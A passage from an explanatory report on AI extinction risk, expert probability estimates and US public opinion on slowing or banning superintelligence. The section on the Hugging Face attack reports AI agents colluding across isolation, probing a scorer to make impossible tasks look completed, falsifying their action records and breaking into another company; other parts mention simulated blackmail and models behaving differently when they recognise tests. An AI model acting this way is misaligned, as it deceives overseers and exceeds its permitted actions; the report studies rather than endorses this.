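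The study is a useful check on careless claims about extinction. It deliberately leaves out whether an AI would want to kill everyone, so it can't give a probability of extinction. It also covers only methods that three people could think of. Stuart Russell told the news agency AFP, in a report published by Prothom Alo, that chimpanzees probably couldn't list all the ways people might wipe them out. He suggested that a superintelligence might remove the oxygen from the atmosphere.

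Vermeer says that none of his extinction scenarios could happen by accident. A campaign to hunt down the last survivors would have to be deliberate, but machines could overheat the planet without intending to kill anyone. They would still need to control industry and be able to run it without people, and both would take time to achieve, giving people time to stop them.

### What the Hugging Face agents were after

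The Hugging Face attack is the best evidence so far about how an AI system behaves when rules hinder it from completing its task. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating it. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises and told them to use only a specified method. The exercises' creators estimated that this restriction made roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the exercises impossible.

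The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make an impossible task look properly completed. Early reports had said they were looking for answers.

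The agents' written reasoning shows that they knew the attack was unethical and outside their instructions. They joined because they thought the research would be useful to the group, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some risked failing their own task to run experiments that others could learn from. At least a fifth were clearly interested in falsifying the records of their actions, and about 7 per cent of the records contained small test falsifications. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents said they wanted to fool the scorer, not people.

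To complete a task, AI systems will sometimes knowingly break rules, work together and try to hide what they did. There is no sign that the agents active on Hugging Face wanted to dominate anyone. Their activity there fell sharply within a day or so, partly because many had finished running and partly because they had found little that would help them trick the scorer. An agent that valued access for its own sake would have had less reason to stop.

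This is only mildly reassuring, because instrumental convergence doesn't require a desire to dominate. Some of the agents broke into another company to get a good score.

The investigation also had important gaps. The agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. One researcher pointed out that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, so their apparent solidarity may have come from that training. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although agents running that model had taken part in the attack. They couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

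URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a second-hand summary of METR's Frontier Risk Report, counts 44 earlier incidents, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. It adds that no company had found clear evidence of a system in ordinary use seeking power over the long term. Anthropic's models have resorted to blackmail in simulations, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, but researchers designed those simulations to see what a model would do under pressure.

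Hubinger himself rates the danger from current models as low, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that current systems can't take control of humanity. The 2026 evidence therefore supports the claims about AI's goals and means much better than the claims about AI defeating humanity and killing everyone.

### Models that recognize a test

Models can often tell when they are being tested, which makes the tests less reassuring. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. Given one of each, the best model would pick out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. In the same year, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that models took fewer covert actions when they believed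 they were being tested.

A company that relies on tests a model can recognize has much the same problem as an inspector who only watches traffic from a marked police car. Drivers slow down when they see the car, so the inspector gets a poor idea of how fast people usually drive. Few of those drivers are planning a crime, and a change in a model's behavior during a test doesn't mean that the model is plotting.

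### Public estimates

Many people have put a number on the danger, but they have rarely put it on the same event.

| Who | When | What would happen | Over what period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | More than 10% |
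| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | Autumn 2026 | Human extinction | Not given | At least 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Autumn 2026 | Human extinction | Not given | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | September 2026 | Human extinction, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | Three years | 70%, reportedly |
| Max Tegmark | September 2026 | People lose control, if the race is "completely unfettered" | The next few decades | "Way above 50%" |
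| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 2025 | AI's future goes "really, really badly" | Not given | 25% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 2025 | Everyone dies, if anyone builds superhuman AI by present methods | Not given | Near certainty |
| AI experts in a forecasting tournament | 2022 | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Superforecasters in the same tournament | 2022 | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
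| Yann LeCun | Undated | Human extinction | Not given | Below 0.01%, as others usually quote him |

Of the individuals in the table, only Hinton and Hubinger estimate the same event over the same period. Tegmark's figure, which he gave to CBS News, is for losing control, which people might survive. Amodei's, in the Associated Press report, could include a dictatorship. Yudkowsky's does not account for how likely anyone is to build superintelligence.

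*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects the estimates by Irving and Williams. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Nanda called his figure "ridiculously high". Nanda and Irving gave their estimates in interviews with Palisade Research, a non-profit that warns about the risks of AI. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and that they do not represent the laboratories as a whole.

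The lowest figures deserve some suspicion too. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, has since found that its forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve. LeCun usually says such percentages are gut feelings, so the tiny number people attribute to him may be more a dismissal of the question than an estimate.

### The latest survey of AI researchers

A survey should be a better guide to researchers' views than a list of those who chose to speak. AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its fourth survey in September 2026, using answers it had collected in December 2024. It wrote to 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

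The main question was how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10 per cent and the mean was 18.3 per cent. In 2023 the median was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). When AI Impacts combined the answers to three versions of the question, 51 per cent of 1,489 researchers gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

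These figures cover both extinction and disempowerment, so a researcher who put extinction at 1 per cent and disempowerment at 9 per cent would also have answered 10 per cent.

The low response rate could greatly affect the results. If the nine in ten who didn't reply would have given an average of 5 per cent, the average for everyone invited would be about 6 per cent instead of 18. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 round. He told Scientific American that many questions took the "AI-doomer" perspective (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). If others refused for the same reason, the results would exaggerate the level of concern among those invited.

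AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that its invitations hid the topic and that it paid people to take part, so that worried researchers would not be much more likely to answer. This probably helped, but it didn't stop people like Dietterich from quitting after they read the questions. The survey may also err in the other direction, because it probably includes too few researchers from the companies building the most advanced models. Those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its list. The survey also predates the events of 2026.

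The wording of a question can change researchers' forecasts dramatically. The median researcher expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but to be able to take over every occupation only by 2098, even though the two milestones are nearly the same.

How the event is defined matters just as much. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 risks from AI each had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed. But a catastrophe in that study could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and a single severe hurricane can cause financial losses that large.

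### What the percentages mean

If the danger were the same every year, a 10 per cent chance over ten years would be about 1 per cent a year:

1 − (1 − 0.10)^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105

At 10 per cent per decade, the total risk would reach 27 per cent in 30 years. The risk probably isn't constant, though. Hubinger worries about future systems, so most of his 10 per cent must fall late in the decade. If all of it fell in the last three years, the risk would be about 3.5 per cent per year.

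A similar calculation explains much of the disagreement. Someone who thinks each of the six steps in the argument is 80 per cent likely, assuming that the steps before it have happened, should put the chance of extinction at

0.8^6 ≈ 0.26

or 26 per cent. That may seem surprisingly low for someone who finds every step probable, but it is higher than the one in six of Russian roulette. At 90 per cent a step the answer is 53 per cent, and at 60 per cent it is just under 5 per cent. Two people can therefore disagree only moderately about each step and end up more than ten times apart.

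In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated about a 5 per cent chance that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2070, with or without causing extinction. He reached this figure by combining the probabilities of six premises, which ranged from 40 to 95 per cent. He later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

Anyone can make a conclusion look unlikely by splitting the argument into more steps, giving each one less than full confidence, and multiplying the probabilities. People also tend to forget that the steps are connected. If a system were clever enough to overcome human resistance, it would probably be clever enough to prevent correction too, so the step about correction should then get more than 80 per cent. The calculation also leaves out other routes to extinction, such as a person using AI to design a plague. Russell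 thinks human misuse is the greater danger over the next year or two.

### Whether such numbers are scientific

Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at the University of New South Wales, called the percentages "absolutely unscientific" in the same article as Russell's comments. Even Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates such a probability is "just making a wild guess".

Nobody can estimate the chance of extinction by AI from past cases, as an insurer does for burglary, because it has never happened. Nor is there a tested theory that would let anyone estimate it the way an engineer estimates the chance of a meltdown in a new reactor, by testing its pumps and valves. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who describe AI as a normal technology, argued in 2024 that estimates of AI extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy.

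People won't learn from experience in time which estimate of the extinction risk is right. Humanity would very probably survive the next year whether the danger were 1 per cent a year or 0.01 per cent, so surviving it would be little evidence for one estimate over the other.

Defenders of numerical estimates of extinction risk reply that people who refuse to give one still have to judge the risk. If a minister who would stop any project with a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone lets one go ahead, she is acting as though the chance is lower, even if she gives no number. This is a fair point, but her decision shows at most an upper limit. She might think the danger is 4 per cent or one in a billion, or she might believe that stopping the project would achieve nothing.

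An explicit probability at least lets other people see and dispute a forecaster's assumptions. However, Hinton does not treat his own figure of 10 per cent as a measurement.

### How small a danger would justify action

American government departments value preventing one death at more than $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At $10 million, cutting a person's risk of death by one in 10,000 is worth $1,000, and doing so for 340 million Americans is worth $340 billion. If the danger of extinction is 10 per cent, a programme that removed a thousandth of it would be worth $340 billion. If the danger is one in 10,000, the highest figure that people attribute to LeCun, the programme would have to remove all of it to be worth the same amount.

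Cheap precautions such as audits and incident reports would therefore be justified even if the risk were very low, provided they did some good. Delay is harder to justify, because people would wait longer for the benefits. If superintelligence would prevent every death, and only people alive today count, a year's delay could be worthwhile at a risk of 10 per cent but never at one in 10,000.

This reasoning fails when the probability is tiny and invented. Someone could equally invent a one in 10,000 chance that superintelligence would save humanity from an asteroid, and the two probabilities would cancel out. We need some evidence that one danger is more likely than the other. The incidents of 2026 provide a little evidence, because AI systems broke rules that people had given them, and nothing comparable suggests that an asteroid is on its way.

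Vermeer accepts that AI might cause extinction but opposes shutting down its development, because people would give up large benefits to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. He recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases, improving surveillance for pandemics and funding research on AI safety. A government could justify the first three without deciding whether Hinton or LeCun is closer to the truth.

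## What the public believes, and whether the framing changes it

The Statement on Superintelligence would keep its prohibition in force until there is "strong public buy-in", so public opinion is part of the dispute. Most Americans tell pollsters that they want AI to develop more slowly and under stricter rules. It is harder to tell how many of them have superintelligence in mind, or would still want a slowdown if they had to give something up for it.

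### The poll released with the Statement

The Future of Life Institute released its own poll alongside the Statement. For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the research firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", which is close to the Statement's definition.

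Sixty-four per cent of respondents opposed developing superhuman AI, at least for now. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* gives the split between "never" and "not until it is safe", and discloses that the Future of Life Institute donates to Transformer's publisher. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) gives the share who wanted superhuman AI as soon as possible.

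| How superhuman AI should be developed | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Never | 30% |
| Only after confirmation that it can be controlled and made safe | 34% |
| "Ambiguous" | 16% |
| Through normal business processes | About 11% |
| As quickly as possible | 5% |

Hardin reports that Max Tegmark said in the press release that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted the 5 per cent in the last row from 100. That counts everyone else as an opponent of the race, including the 11 per cent who would leave superhuman AI to normal business processes (roughly how companies are developing it now), the ambiguous group, and the roughly 4 per cent who fit none of the rows. Tegmark could reply that wanting ordinary business is different from wanting a race, but the poll supports a figure of 64 per cent.

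In a separate question, 73 per cent supported "slow, heavily regulated" development and 12 per cent opposed it. Sixty-four per cent supported an immediate pause until AI is proven safe. Respondents could support more than one approach. Among people who work in AI, 52 per cent supported unrestricted development, but heavy regulation was their most popular choice, so some must have supported both.

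The description probably influenced the answers. Respondents were told that superhuman AI could outmanoeuvre human organizations, and that many researchers thought it might follow human-level AI within months or even weeks. The description also mentioned "enormous benefits", so it wasn't one-sided, but the 64 per cent is the opinion of people who had just had a short briefing. Pollsters can hardly avoid this, because now that President Trump has renamed all AI "Super Intelligence", answers to a question that used the word without explaining it would be even harder to interpret.

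Bryson Gillette also found that 72 per cent of the people who scored highest on a quiz about AI opposed developing superhuman AI under present conditions, compared with 49 per cent of those who scored lowest. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the quiz gave points for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so people who had followed the alarming news scored higher. People who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert were more open to development.

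The poll suggests that the Statement's two conditions are connected. If scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, the 34 per cent who want to wait might accept it. Together with those who gave ambiguous answers and those already willing, they would make up about two thirds of adults. The other 30 per cent say it should never be built, so a scientific consensus might win over a majority but would still leave a large minority opposed.

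### Slowing down and stopping

Independent pollsters have mostly asked about the pace of AI in general. In September 2026 the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that 64 per cent of adults thought AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). A Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, asked whether slowing down would be good or bad. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from 30 September, let people choose between slowing and stopping.

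Earlier polls show how much the choices matter. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* compares two polls from 2023, one of them by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group. YouGov (2026) asked about the pace of AI development several times in spring 2026.

| Poll | Share wanting AI to go slower | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| AIMS, 2023 | Too fast: about 49% | Pace is fine 30%, too slow 2.5%, uncertain 19% |
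| AI Policy Institute, 2023 | Slow down: 72% | Speed up 8% |
| YouGov, May 2026 | Too fast: 71% | Too slow 2% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Too fast: 64% | About right 27%, too slow 8% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | Slowing down would be good: 55% | Bad 13%, the rest unsure or silent |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Slow down 47%, stop until safety can be evaluated 30% | Everyone else 23% |

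The two 2023 polls of the same public differ by 23 points. The Reuters/Ipsos figure looks low because nearly a third of respondents gave no opinion. Among those who gave one, about four in five favoured slowing down. When the AI Policy Institute gave people more detail, support for slowing down stayed at 72 per cent, but support for speeding up rose from 8 to 15 per cent. The size of the majority for slowing down depends on the question, but only a small minority in each of these polls wants AI to go faster.

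Quinnipiac's result is the most useful for comparing support for a ban with support for a slowdown, because respondents saw both options. More of them chose to slow down than to stop, and even those who chose to stop might allow development to resume once somebody had evaluated its safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, based on a survey in mid-September, likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. But these questions were about powerful AI generally, and a person could want chatbots to improve more slowly while wanting nobody to build a superintelligence.

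The party gap may be growing. In spring 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly. By September about three quarters of Democrats but about half of Republicans told AP-NORC the same. Trump had publicly opposed a slowdown that month, which may have changed some Republicans' minds, but differences between the two polls could also explain the wider gap. The polls also differ on age. AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60, whereas YouGov found younger adults slightly more content with the pace.

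### What happens when the question mentions China

Companies have used the race with China to argue against regulation, but most respondents in two polls favoured caution even when the question mentioned international competition. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 per cent said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23 per cent said it was more important for America to stay ahead of the world. Balara (2025), in *Fox News Poll*, reports that eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China.

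Both questions make caution easy to choose, since few people object to safety, responsibility or care. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes a harder question from April 2026, which told voters the possible drawbacks of stricter rules. A majority still chose the rules. Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?* reports that a 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute presented the argument that America should beat China in the race in five different ways, and a majority rejected it each time. In the same poll, 63 per cent said regulation should actively prevent superintelligence.

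Even these questions don't describe what supporters of the race fear most, which is living under a Chinese government that alone controls a superintelligence. A voter who would accept losing the American lead in software might do almost anything to avoid living under such a government.

People also want to compete with China when they don't have to give up safety. CBS News found that most Americans wanted their country to develop AI faster than China, even though they wanted development to slow down. The two wishes are compatible if China slows down too. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 59 per cent called competing with other countries a good reason to develop superhuman AI, although most respondents opposed developing it for now.

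But China is rarely people's first concern. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. In June 2026 Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54 per cent of Republicans thought being the leader in AI was important, compared with 34 per cent of Democrats.

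### Extinction among other worries

In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 73 per cent of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. A week later, Reuters/Ipsos reported that 62 per cent of registered voters thought AI could get out of control and put humanity's future at risk, according to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. A March 2025 YouGov poll, cited by the Future of Life Institute, found only 37 per cent concerned that AI could cause the end of the human race.

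Much of the difference between these figures probably comes from the wording of the questions, rather than from a steep rise in fear. In August 2025, before the attack on Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation, Reuters/Ipsos had already found roughly the same share as its later 62 per cent. A respondent needs little worry to be "somewhat concerned" that something "could potentially" happen, and can agree that AI could get out of control while thinking it very unlikely.

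Quinnipiac asked respondents which worried them more, people using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents. Even after a summer of news about rogue agents, 52 per cent chose people using AI and 33 per cent chose autonomous agents.

In the October poll reported by CNA, 84 per cent of voters called AI a threat to American workers, compared with 74 per cent for foreign competition, 73 per cent for large corporations and 60 per cent for illegal immigration. These figures don't measure how much voters care about the threat. A voter could agree that AI threatens workers and still choose a candidate because of petrol prices.

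### What people bring up themselves

Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025) found that 57 per cent of adults rated AI's risks to society as high. Pew asked this group to explain why in their own words, rather than choose from a list. The most common reason, given by 27 per cent, was that AI would erode human abilities and relationships, for instance by making people lazy. False information was mentioned by 18 per cent, and 17 per cent doubted that people could control AI.

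About one adult in ten brought up control without prompting. Some of them may have meant something more ordinary than a machine takeover. One man Pew quotes complained that society would be "too slow to regulate and control AI", which could apply as well to deepfakes. People gave these answers before the incidents of 2026, so they might bring up control more often today.

Newspapers and specialists talk about AI differently. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, analysed millions of newspaper articles and Twitter posts by computer, and interviewed 57 AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. They identify three recurring debates:

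- whether people design an AI system from the top down or its abilities emerge from training on a huge scale;
- whether AI is a tool or something more like a mind;
- how people should use AI, and especially whether to speed up its development or slow it down.

The last debate resembles the one over the race. Anthis and colleagues warn that nuanced positions are hard to promote when people fall back on a familiar frame. Someone who hears every proposal as "faster" or "slower" may miss the difference between banning superintelligence and auditing a chatbot. But the interviewees work with AI, and the researchers asked them about topics the computer had found, so the interviews are better evidence of how professionals make sense of the debate than of what the public would raise unprompted.

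### Preferences in seven countries

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. They showed respondents pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and asked which one they preferred in each pair. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or technology companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. Because these features varied at random, the researchers could work out how much each one influenced people's choices.

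Safety had the most influence. Proposals that put it first won about 56 per cent of the time, and those that put innovation first about 44 per cent, a gap of 12 percentage points. Preferences for governments over companies, and for international over national rules, were about a quarter as strong. Gaps in such experiments tend to be smaller than in ordinary polls, because a person who wants safety may still reject a proposal that puts safety first if it also puts companies in charge.

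The results are less encouraging for supporters of a treaty. People in five countries favoured international rules, but Chinese respondents preferred national ones and Americans had no clear preference. The preference for safety was also weak enough in China that it could have been chance. Still, respondents across the seven countries rated even the less popular options above the midpoint of the scale, so few seem firmly opposed to international rules. The proposals concerned AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, and people might feel differently about superintelligence.

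### Trust in whoever would enforce the rules

Americans want rules for AI but have little confidence in the people who would write or follow them. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86 per cent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 74 per cent had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. Gallup (2026) found that 27 per cent trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31 per cent a year earlier. The Annenberg Public Policy Center reports that 65 per cent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, but about four in ten adults told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party on AI.

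It is unclear whether this distrust makes people less willing to regulate. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed a 2023 American survey and found that people who trusted the government more were more likely to support both slowing AI and banning some of it. Lundgren and Tallberg found no link between trust in government and support for regulation. But they asked only whether AI needs regulation at all, and a person who distrusts the federal government may agree that it does but be reluctant to let the government ban a technology.

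### Experiments that change the frame

Comparing polls is a poor way to measure the effect of framing, because the samples and the news change along with the wording. In an experiment, researchers give randomly chosen groups different texts and then ask everyone the same question.

In June 2018 the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran an experiment with 2,000 Americans on the idea of an AI arms race with China. On average, people weakly agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, and also that it should work with China to avoid an arms race. Those who had read about the dangers of an arms race agreed more strongly with co-operating than with investing. The word "race" therefore doesn't necessarily make people want to win one, at least when the text also explains what might go wrong. But the experiment is eight years old and was about weapons.

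Bullock and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Heinrich and Witko in which describing AI as a replacement for workers increased support for regulation, but only among people who knew more about technology. Job loss also raised more concern than extinction in the message tests by Trippenbach and colleagues.

None of these experiments compares how much all three frames (the race with China, extinction and job loss) change support for a pause. Together, the experiments suggest that a campaign for stricter rules would do better to talk about jobs than about extinction. Talking about jobs could win votes for regulation without persuading anyone that superintelligence is dangerous, and voters worried about jobs might be satisfied with retraining schemes or a tax on AI.

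### The November elections

Democrats won control of Congress in the elections of 3 November 2026, after a campaign in which AI was a significant issue. The result does not show that voters rejected superintelligence, because they had many other reasons to choose between the parties, and Bernie Sanders, the best-known supporter of a ban, wasn't up for re-election. In an earlier AP-NORC poll, only about half of Democrats said their own party was better equipped to handle AI.

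Voters' most direct disputes with the industry were about data centres. In October 56 per cent of registered voters supported limits on building them, including 69 per cent of Democrats and 43 per cent of Republicans, according to CNA. Candidates from both parties called for a pause in construction. The complaints were mainly about noise and rising electricity bills, so people who opposed a data centre near their home might accept one in another state, even if it trained the same model.

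Local opposition could still slow AI down if it made computing power scarcer. But it would do so regardless of risk, because complaints about noise apply equally to a data centre that serves hospital software and one that trains a superintelligence.

The Associated Press reports that in December a group called Irreplaceable launched a campaign, costing at least a million dollars, to halt all frontier AI development. It is modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. In November 1982 voters in eight of nine states approved measures calling for a freeze on nuclear weapons, but two years later 49 states voted to re-elect Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze.
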